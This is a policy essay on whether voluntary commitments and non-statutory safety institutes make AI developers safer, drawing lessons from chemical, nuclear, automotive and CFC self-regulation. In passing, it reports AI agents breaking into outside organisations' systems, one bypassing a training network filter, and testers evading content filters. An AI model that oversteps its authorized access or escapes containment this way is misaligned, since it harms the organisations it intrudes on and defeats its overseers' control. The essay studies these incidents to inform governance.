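Researchers also disagree about voluntary pollution programs in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found them quite effective and others that found no effect. They list only two that found harm, by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, and both examined the emissions of Responsible Care members. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that when Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies, the results were disappointing. Darnall partly blamed weak goals and said that companies outside a program might set harder ones.

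### What happened after the audits began

The industry responded to an obvious weakness, the lack of outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed third-party certification.

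This change lets researchers compare members and non-members before and after audits became compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it probably would have detected a large one.

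An auditor can check only what the code requires. If the new system still let companies choose how much to reduce their chemical releases, a plant could pass its audit without reducing them at all. The White House accord's auditors may face the same problem if the AI companies set vague minimum standards for their controls.

AI companies have one advantage over the chemical industry. Responsible Care had about 160 members by 1996, so a company that fell behind could go unnoticed. The accord has six signatories, and each would quickly notice if another fell behind.

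### A private institute with a regulator behind it

King later concluded that a program needed more than audits. Effective programs also use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, according to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of his research.

The nuclear industry regulated itself under the threat of government enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses the institute to argue that an industry can develop a safety culture before regulators write it into rules. But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed when the institute was founded. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a member. The commission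 then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The institute could therefore write the detailed norms and leave punishment to the commission, which might step in if a plant manager ignored the institute's advice. Joseph Rees, who wrote a study of the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

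His evidence is much harder to test than the evidence on chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in the earlier version of their paper that when nearly every company in a concentrated industry joins a program at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The commission was also regulating the same plants throughout, so improvements could have come from its work, from the institute's or from the shock of the accident. Anyone who tries to measure the effect of an accord that most leading AI developers have signed will face the same difficulty.

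King and Lenox also mention that regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies. A company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival that spent less. AI developers have no such protection from competition, and no US agency, including CAISI, has the nuclear commission's standing authority to close an unsafe operation. The AI Kill Switch Act would create similar authority.

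### When one company moves alone

Responsible Care and the nuclear institute were joint efforts by whole industries, but the three-point seat belt came from one company. Arbel recounts that Volvo made it standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. The rest of the industry believed that safety didn't sell. In a 1956 safety campaign, Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no advantage over its rivals.

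Federal law required seat belts in new passenger cars nine years after Volvo's decision. By then, legislators could see a working design in cars on the road. Volvo says seat belts have since saved more than a million lives. But for those nine years, a buyer's protection depended on which company had made the car.

The seat belt is a weak basis for a general rule. People remember it because it worked, and there is no list of failed safety inventions to compare it with. It is also unclear from this case whether Volvo's example made the law come sooner, though the case does show that a company can do the technical work years before anyone requires its rivals to follow.

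A seat belt is also unusually easy to copy into law, because an inspector can see whether a car has one and it does much the same job in every car. Arbel, who favors tax credits and other rewards for AI safety, admits that "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". He adds that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a developer can present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. A legislature that copied such a test into law could require very little.

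DuPont's decision to give up CFCs had a faster effect. The company was the world's leading producer, but its patents had long expired and profit margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 1999. New evidence of damage to the ozone layer appeared in March 1988, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had changed the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. Lyon writes that many people credited DuPont's promise with the tighter limits.

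In the forestalling models, a company that can improve safety cheaply has a reason to hide this from governments. DuPont let governments see that it could replace CFCs. It was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, so a ban would move customers from low-margin CFCs to products on which it could earn much more. An AI developer could likewise show legislators that a strict safeguard is affordable, but it would profit from the resulting law only if its rivals found the safeguard harder to adopt or had to buy it from the developer.

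## What AI companies did under voluntary commitments

AI companies mostly make promises that can't be measured directly, such as testing a model thoroughly or guarding it against theft. Researchers checking whether the companies kept these promises have therefore had to turn them into checklists.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies that signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

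The first version covered only models more powerful than anything already released, so companies had promised nothing about new models weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to vague wording. For instance, nobody had defined what a company must do to "protect children".

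The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them | 92 |
| Publish reports on what models can and can't do | 64 |
| Research risks to society | 55 |
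| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53 |
| Have people attack models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) | 35 |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17 or 23 |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result. The bottom score has two values because the paper gives Palantir 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the charts. With either value, most companies published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. Some may have good security but avoid publishing details that could help thieves.

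Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sales. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. All 16 got the point for joining a forum on AI safety, since they belonged to a consortium run by the US safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for giving the government information that wasn't public.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business already fitted the promises more closely. Researchers had the same problem with Responsible Care, where the companies that joined differed from the others to begin with. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but it is unclear how much of that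 it would have earned without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to meet each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

### The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising among other things to publish a safety framework. Others joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that existed and listed six companies that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

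Researchers at SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them and who inside the company is responsible. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

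Eight companies appear in both audits.

| Company | White House commitments (%) | Safety framework (%) | Governance part of the framework (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 | 49 |
| Google | 77 | 20 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 | 25 |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 | 21 |
| Meta | 67 | 21 | 15 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 | 23 |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 | 7 |

The other four frameworks came from G42 (24 percent), xAI (16), Magic (11) and Naver (10), and the median score of all 12 was 18 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The first two columns aren't on the same scale, because SaferAI compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice, but the companies rank in much the same order in both.

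A framework that combined the best provision AI companies have already promised on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined framework would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Boards and auditors in banking and aviation solved many of these governance problems long ago, and most AI companies could copy their solutions but haven't. In risk analysis, even the combined framework would score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Some of the best provisions may also have been easy to promise, because a company whose models are well behind the frontier may never have to act on them. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

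Nine of the 12 frameworks score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. None scores as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept; words like "severe" leave the company to decide. The median score on measures against losing control of a model is 6 percent, which looks worse since OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

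Several frameworks also make a company's duties depend on its rivals. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a release would add to that already posed by competitors' models. If enough frameworks include clauses like these, the most careless company could in effect set the standard for everyone.

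The chemical industry's record suggested that AI companies would protect their own property better than they protect the public, and their written provisions fit that pattern. The best combination of provisions scores 74 percent for security against theft and similar losses, but only 40 percent for safeguards against misuse by customers. Stelling and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that companies can borrow security rules from ordinary cybersecurity but have no similar source for rules on misuse.

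### What the scores miss

xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. Grok 4 also exceeded specific limits on cyber capability that an early draft of the framework had set. The final text of August 2025 omitted those limits and weakened the company's promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, changing "would" to "may". xAI gave no clear reason for these changes.

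A company with strict internal rules but a thin public document could also score lower than it should. Under the criteria, a company gets credit for having a threshold, even one so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more widely, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

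Neither audit covers the events of 2026. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, and Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Models from the two companies at the top of both lists broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The Hugging Face breach was one case. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had got into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents show that a company can score high and still have a serious failure, but they don't prove that the scores are worthless. Both companies test their models hard and publish some of what goes wrong, so a less open company could have had similar trouble without anyone knowing.

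### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally linked each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

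Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this pledge (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind.

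Han and colleagues' race model supports the second half of that argument, since a developer that stays safe alone wins nothing. The first half depends on how many developers there are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three frontier companies adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. If one pauses, the chance falls from 6 percent to 4, a meaningful drop. With 20 such companies, the same pause would make little difference. Because only a few companies are at the frontier, Anthropic's argument needs a further assumption, such as that its rivals would gain its customers and take more risks than it would have.

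People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Version 2.2 did contain a clause allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. But the employee concedes that readers could easily have understood the pledge as "binding ourselves to the mast". Commenters on the post argued over whether an earlier essay on such commitments implied that a company would pause alone.

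Critics thought Anthropic had given up its central promise just as it was becoming burdensome. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Others had never counted on the promise. In a thread under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, had ever trusted the policy. A promise can forestall a campaign for a law only if the likely campaigners believe it. If they never did, Anthropic lost little protection against one by dropping the promise.

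The prospect of law may also have contributed. The threat of a federal law was weak in February 2026, when the White House was attacking state AI laws, so Anthropic had less to gain from a pledge. California's frontier law also lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives any company a reason to promise less. But Anthropic had published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and that document may be the one the law applies to. GovAI reports neither motive. Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation, though it comes mostly from Anthropic itself.

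Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic with xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic explained its decision at length. Anthropic also did not break its word, since the rule allowed the change it made. People who had relied on the pledge had nothing to enforce.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also suspended for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

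OpenAI paused work several times. On 7 August it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which had already taken place, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

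On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any tests or uses that gave them tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

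On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and made a new commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's promise thus drew a similar one from its closest rival, a response Anthropic had said was missing in February. But the value of embedded evaluators will depend on whether they can publish what they find, and all 12 frameworks scored zero on that point.

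### Why did the companies pause?

The frameworks explain some of this. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's own framework, and the company restricted work on Astra when it thought the model might have reached that level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached it, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the strongest cyber abilities held back. The framework seems to have influenced how OpenAI released the model more than whether it released it. Anthropic's pause is harder to credit to a framework, because the company had already deleted its pause rule.

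Incidents fit the timing of the pauses better. OpenAI's August training pause followed the Hugging Face breach, its September pause came within days of the agent's escape, and Anthropic's pause followed the breaches it had disclosed in July. But a public break-in also alarms customers and legislators, so the timing can't show whether the companies were worried about the break-in itself or about how customers and legislators would react.

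Market pressure plausibly explains why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, since few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It doesn't explain the pause in training well, because customers never see training and a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Legal risk is another possible reason for the pause, since an agent that breaks into somebody's computers during training can lead to a lawsuit even if Congress passes no new law.

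A new law was more likely after July. In the forestalling models, companies offer more when a law becomes more likely, and a pause might be part of a larger offer. But Reuters reported that OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September, which is odd for a company trying to prevent any law, though it might hope for a mild one. Axios reported that President Trump had rejected new guardrails by 14 September, and OpenAI's broadest pause came after that.

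Incidents are probably the main cause, with fear of liability and regulation strengthening the companies' response. Better evidence could overturn this conclusion.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Internal records that cite a threshold written before the incident, and a restart once the company meets the written condition |
| Incidents | A pause after a failure that nobody outside the company knew about |
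| Market | Delayed products while training continues, or a pause after customers cancel contracts |
| Prospect of law | Pauses at companies that had no incident when a bill advances, and restarts when it stalls |

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. If Meta had no serious incident of its own, it may have been responding to its rivals' incidents, to the US government or to a problem it found in testing.

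### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September six chief executives or founders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company undertakes to do four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full:

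- monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing what doesn't;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the auditors' reports.

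The accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the signatories say they are committed "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

Some of the accord's steps would be new for some companies, at least compared with the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic scored 75 percent on outside audits and OpenAI 50 percent, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10 percent each. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI, of the six companies, had a well-described board committee for risk. If all six carry out the accord, it should change more at Google, Meta and xAI than at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised the most.

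By early December the visible result was the timetable for auditors and minimum standards. According to CNA, the companies also agreed to form the internal team by the end of December and to announce by then a process for controls that stop models from entering other systems "in unexpected ways", the failure behind the summer's breaches. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditors, who may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against. The wording on board committees is softer, since the companies only "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at about the same time.

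The accord is a partial improvement by the standards Wang and colleagues recommended after studying the 2023 commitments. They wanted commitments to specify what counts as fulfilling them, and the December dates do this for hiring an auditor but not for passing an audit. They wanted duties that fit each company's business, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same four duties as OpenAI. They also wanted the public to be able to check the results, but the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Anyone who repeats the 2025 audit for these promises will be able to see whether a company hired an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor found.

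## What safety institutes achieved without legal powers

AISI and CAISI can in principle offer a more independent check than the White House accord's auditors, because governments pay their staff, who can publish what they find. But the institutes can test only the models that developers agree to show them, and they can't stop a release.

### Setting a standard without issuing rules

An institute can influence developers by choosing what to test. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry test called DualChem, the first from its partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests, while DualChem has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 models Scale tested got about half of the questions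 right, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. If governments adopt the test, a developer that has trained its model to refuse only blatant requests will look bad.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. The best models scored about 67 percent on DualChem, which measures their knowledge of chemistry but doesn't establish whether they are safe to release. AISI's hacking test has a clearer criterion for success, which is completing a simulated 32-step attack on a network. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even one success shows that the model can complete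 the attack, though only in a simulation.

AISI's published findings on Mythos gave outsiders a way to check Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous for general release. The findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Institutes also provide staff and methods to people who write guidance or law. Nine AISI staff served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio and colleagues fully controlled the report's content. In the United States, CAISI worked with two security agencies on ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected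 activity and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. The accord's signatories could copy these practices into their minimum standards, in which case CAISI will have helped write the standard that applies in practice, without any power to impose it.

### AISI's access to models

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, AI developers agreed to let the new UK institute test their models before release. Within six months, Politico reported that some had not done so. This worried MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2024 the committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, according to Wired-Gov.

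The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the committee's chair in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

AISI's agreements with the main developers let it assess models' capabilities and risks before deployment, but they are voluntary. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act if AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

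AISI's access looked less secure by July 2026 than it had in April, when it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. In June the US government temporarily stopped Anthropic from offering its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign users. On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told ministers that the US had delayed British access to advanced models "in recent weeks". According to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not dispute this. He talked instead about how Britain could gain leverage by securing chips, finding more suppliers and building some technologies itself.

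Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. TNW, citing the Financial Times, calls this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to MPs that the institute did not have access. Anthropic had told the institute that no organization outside the United States had the model.

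Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but other reports name only one withheld model, Mythos 5.1.

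The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official as calling it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The earlier June executive order also provides for 30 days of voluntary government access before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", as quoted by the America First Policy Institute. AISI would presumably be one of those partners. A developer in a hurry could then release its model as soon as the US review ended, leaving AISI no time to test it.

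By 12 October AISI was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan announced this but did not name the other models. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Britain's postponed AI bill

The UK has had a leading safety institute for three years but still has no law on frontier AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the Conservative government that founded the institute set conditions for passing one: existing protections and legal powers had to be inadequate, and ministers had to doubt that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The reports of refused access in 2024 already gave ministers a reason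 for that doubt, since the condition covers all parties and one refusal is enough to raise it.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 went further and agreed that Britain needed a law. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so the change might not have given AISI any right to demand a model.

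No such law had followed by 2026. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker pressed for legislation and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

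On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that the announcement contains no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Even the reporting duty might fall only on victims, such as a hospital or power company attacked by an AI agent.

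*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, contains the most detailed proposal so far. Byrne's committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to access models or any power to stop a release. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the bill would create a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could pause dangerous training or forbid a release.

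In the forestalling models, a revocable promise lasts only as long as the threat of a law. The threat of a British law was weak throughout this period, yet developers kept giving their models to AISI. They probably had other reasons to cooperate, such as skilled help with finding flaws and good relations with a government that might buy their products. But those reasons could be much weaker for a developer with plenty of its own testers.

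### CAISI's dependence on the White House

The American institute began with the same kind of voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and the institute also works with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

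La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a reprint of an AP report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the center hired a director, but the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency has also served as its acting director since then. One bill drafted in June would have raised the center's funding to an average of $100 million a year.

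The center also stopped publishing its evaluations. As late as July, it had released a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the center refused to publish its findings on how Chinese AI systems manipulate content, and asked why it had no permanent director. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

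Other parts of the government were becoming more secretive too. The process for deciding which models the June executive order covers is classified. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Classified tests may find as much as public ones, and officials have good reasons not to publish instructions for attacks. But companies can't treat a test they haven't seen as a standard, and the public can't tell whether a developer ignored the result.

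PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. Both could happen. Unlike an informal arrangement, a statute could protect the center's funding and its right to publish. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) told the administration that a rigorous and predictable way of evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

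### Did tests change safeguards or releases?

The clearest successes date from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also credited AISI with finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and it fixed some of those weaknesses.

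Anthropic gave a similar account that month in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. The company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking that one trick.

These are real changes, and a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products. But it does have a reason to choose which flaws to describe, so readers hear about the ones it fixed quickly and not about any it left alone.

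Evidence that a test changed a release is much harder to find. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos when it announced the model, six days before AISI published its findings. AISI may have shared results privately before then, but nothing public shows that they affected the decision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies run most such tests themselves, so these releases don't show much about the institutes' influence.

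| When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Some developers keep models from AISI before release | Politico, cited by MPs |
| Published Sep 2025 | OpenAI fixes two flaws that CAISI found | OpenAI |
| Published Sep 2025 | OpenAI repairs biological safeguards after AISI's tests | OpenAI |
| Published Sep 2025 | Anthropic redesigns a safeguard after government tests | Anthropic |
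| Apr 2026 | AISI tests Mythos, which Anthropic restricts | AISI on the test, Anthropic on the restriction |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI's test | Financial Times, confirmed by AISI |
| Sep 2026 | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with no announced effect on the launch | AISI and the UK government |

For all three safeguard changes, the only evidence is a statement from the company that made the change. The refusals are somewhat better supported, because journalists reported them and AISI confirmed the 2026 refusal. There seems to be no public case of a developer releasing a model against an institute's advice, but this is weak evidence that developers follow such advice, since an institute could give it in private.

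When the US government changed a release in 2026, it relied on executive authority. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the government issued the directive restricting Anthropic's models three days after Fable 5 launched, partly because of a disagreement over a suspected security flaw. Earlier, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried about misuse and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. That request had no legal force either, but a president, unlike AISI, can follow a request with an export ban.

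### Would legal powers have helped?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The fixes of 2025 support this argument. A company that shows a flaw to an adviser gets help repairing it, without the risk of a fine it would face from a regulator. De Zoete likewise credits "trusted relationships" for AISI's access to the models that matter most.

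Whether legal powers would work better than voluntary access depends on how much more companies would hide. Suppose AISI finds 10 serious flaws a year through voluntary access and companies fix 8 of them. If legal powers made companies fix every flaw but also made them more guarded, AISI would have to find at least 8 a year for the public to be no worse off. Nobody has measured how many flaws companies fix under voluntary access or how many AISI would find with legal powers.

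The opposing view is that an institute without powers "has no teeth", as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex put it after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Such a law in Britain could have helped in 2024 if the developers who held back their models were selling them there, because they would have had to either allow a test or lose their British customers.

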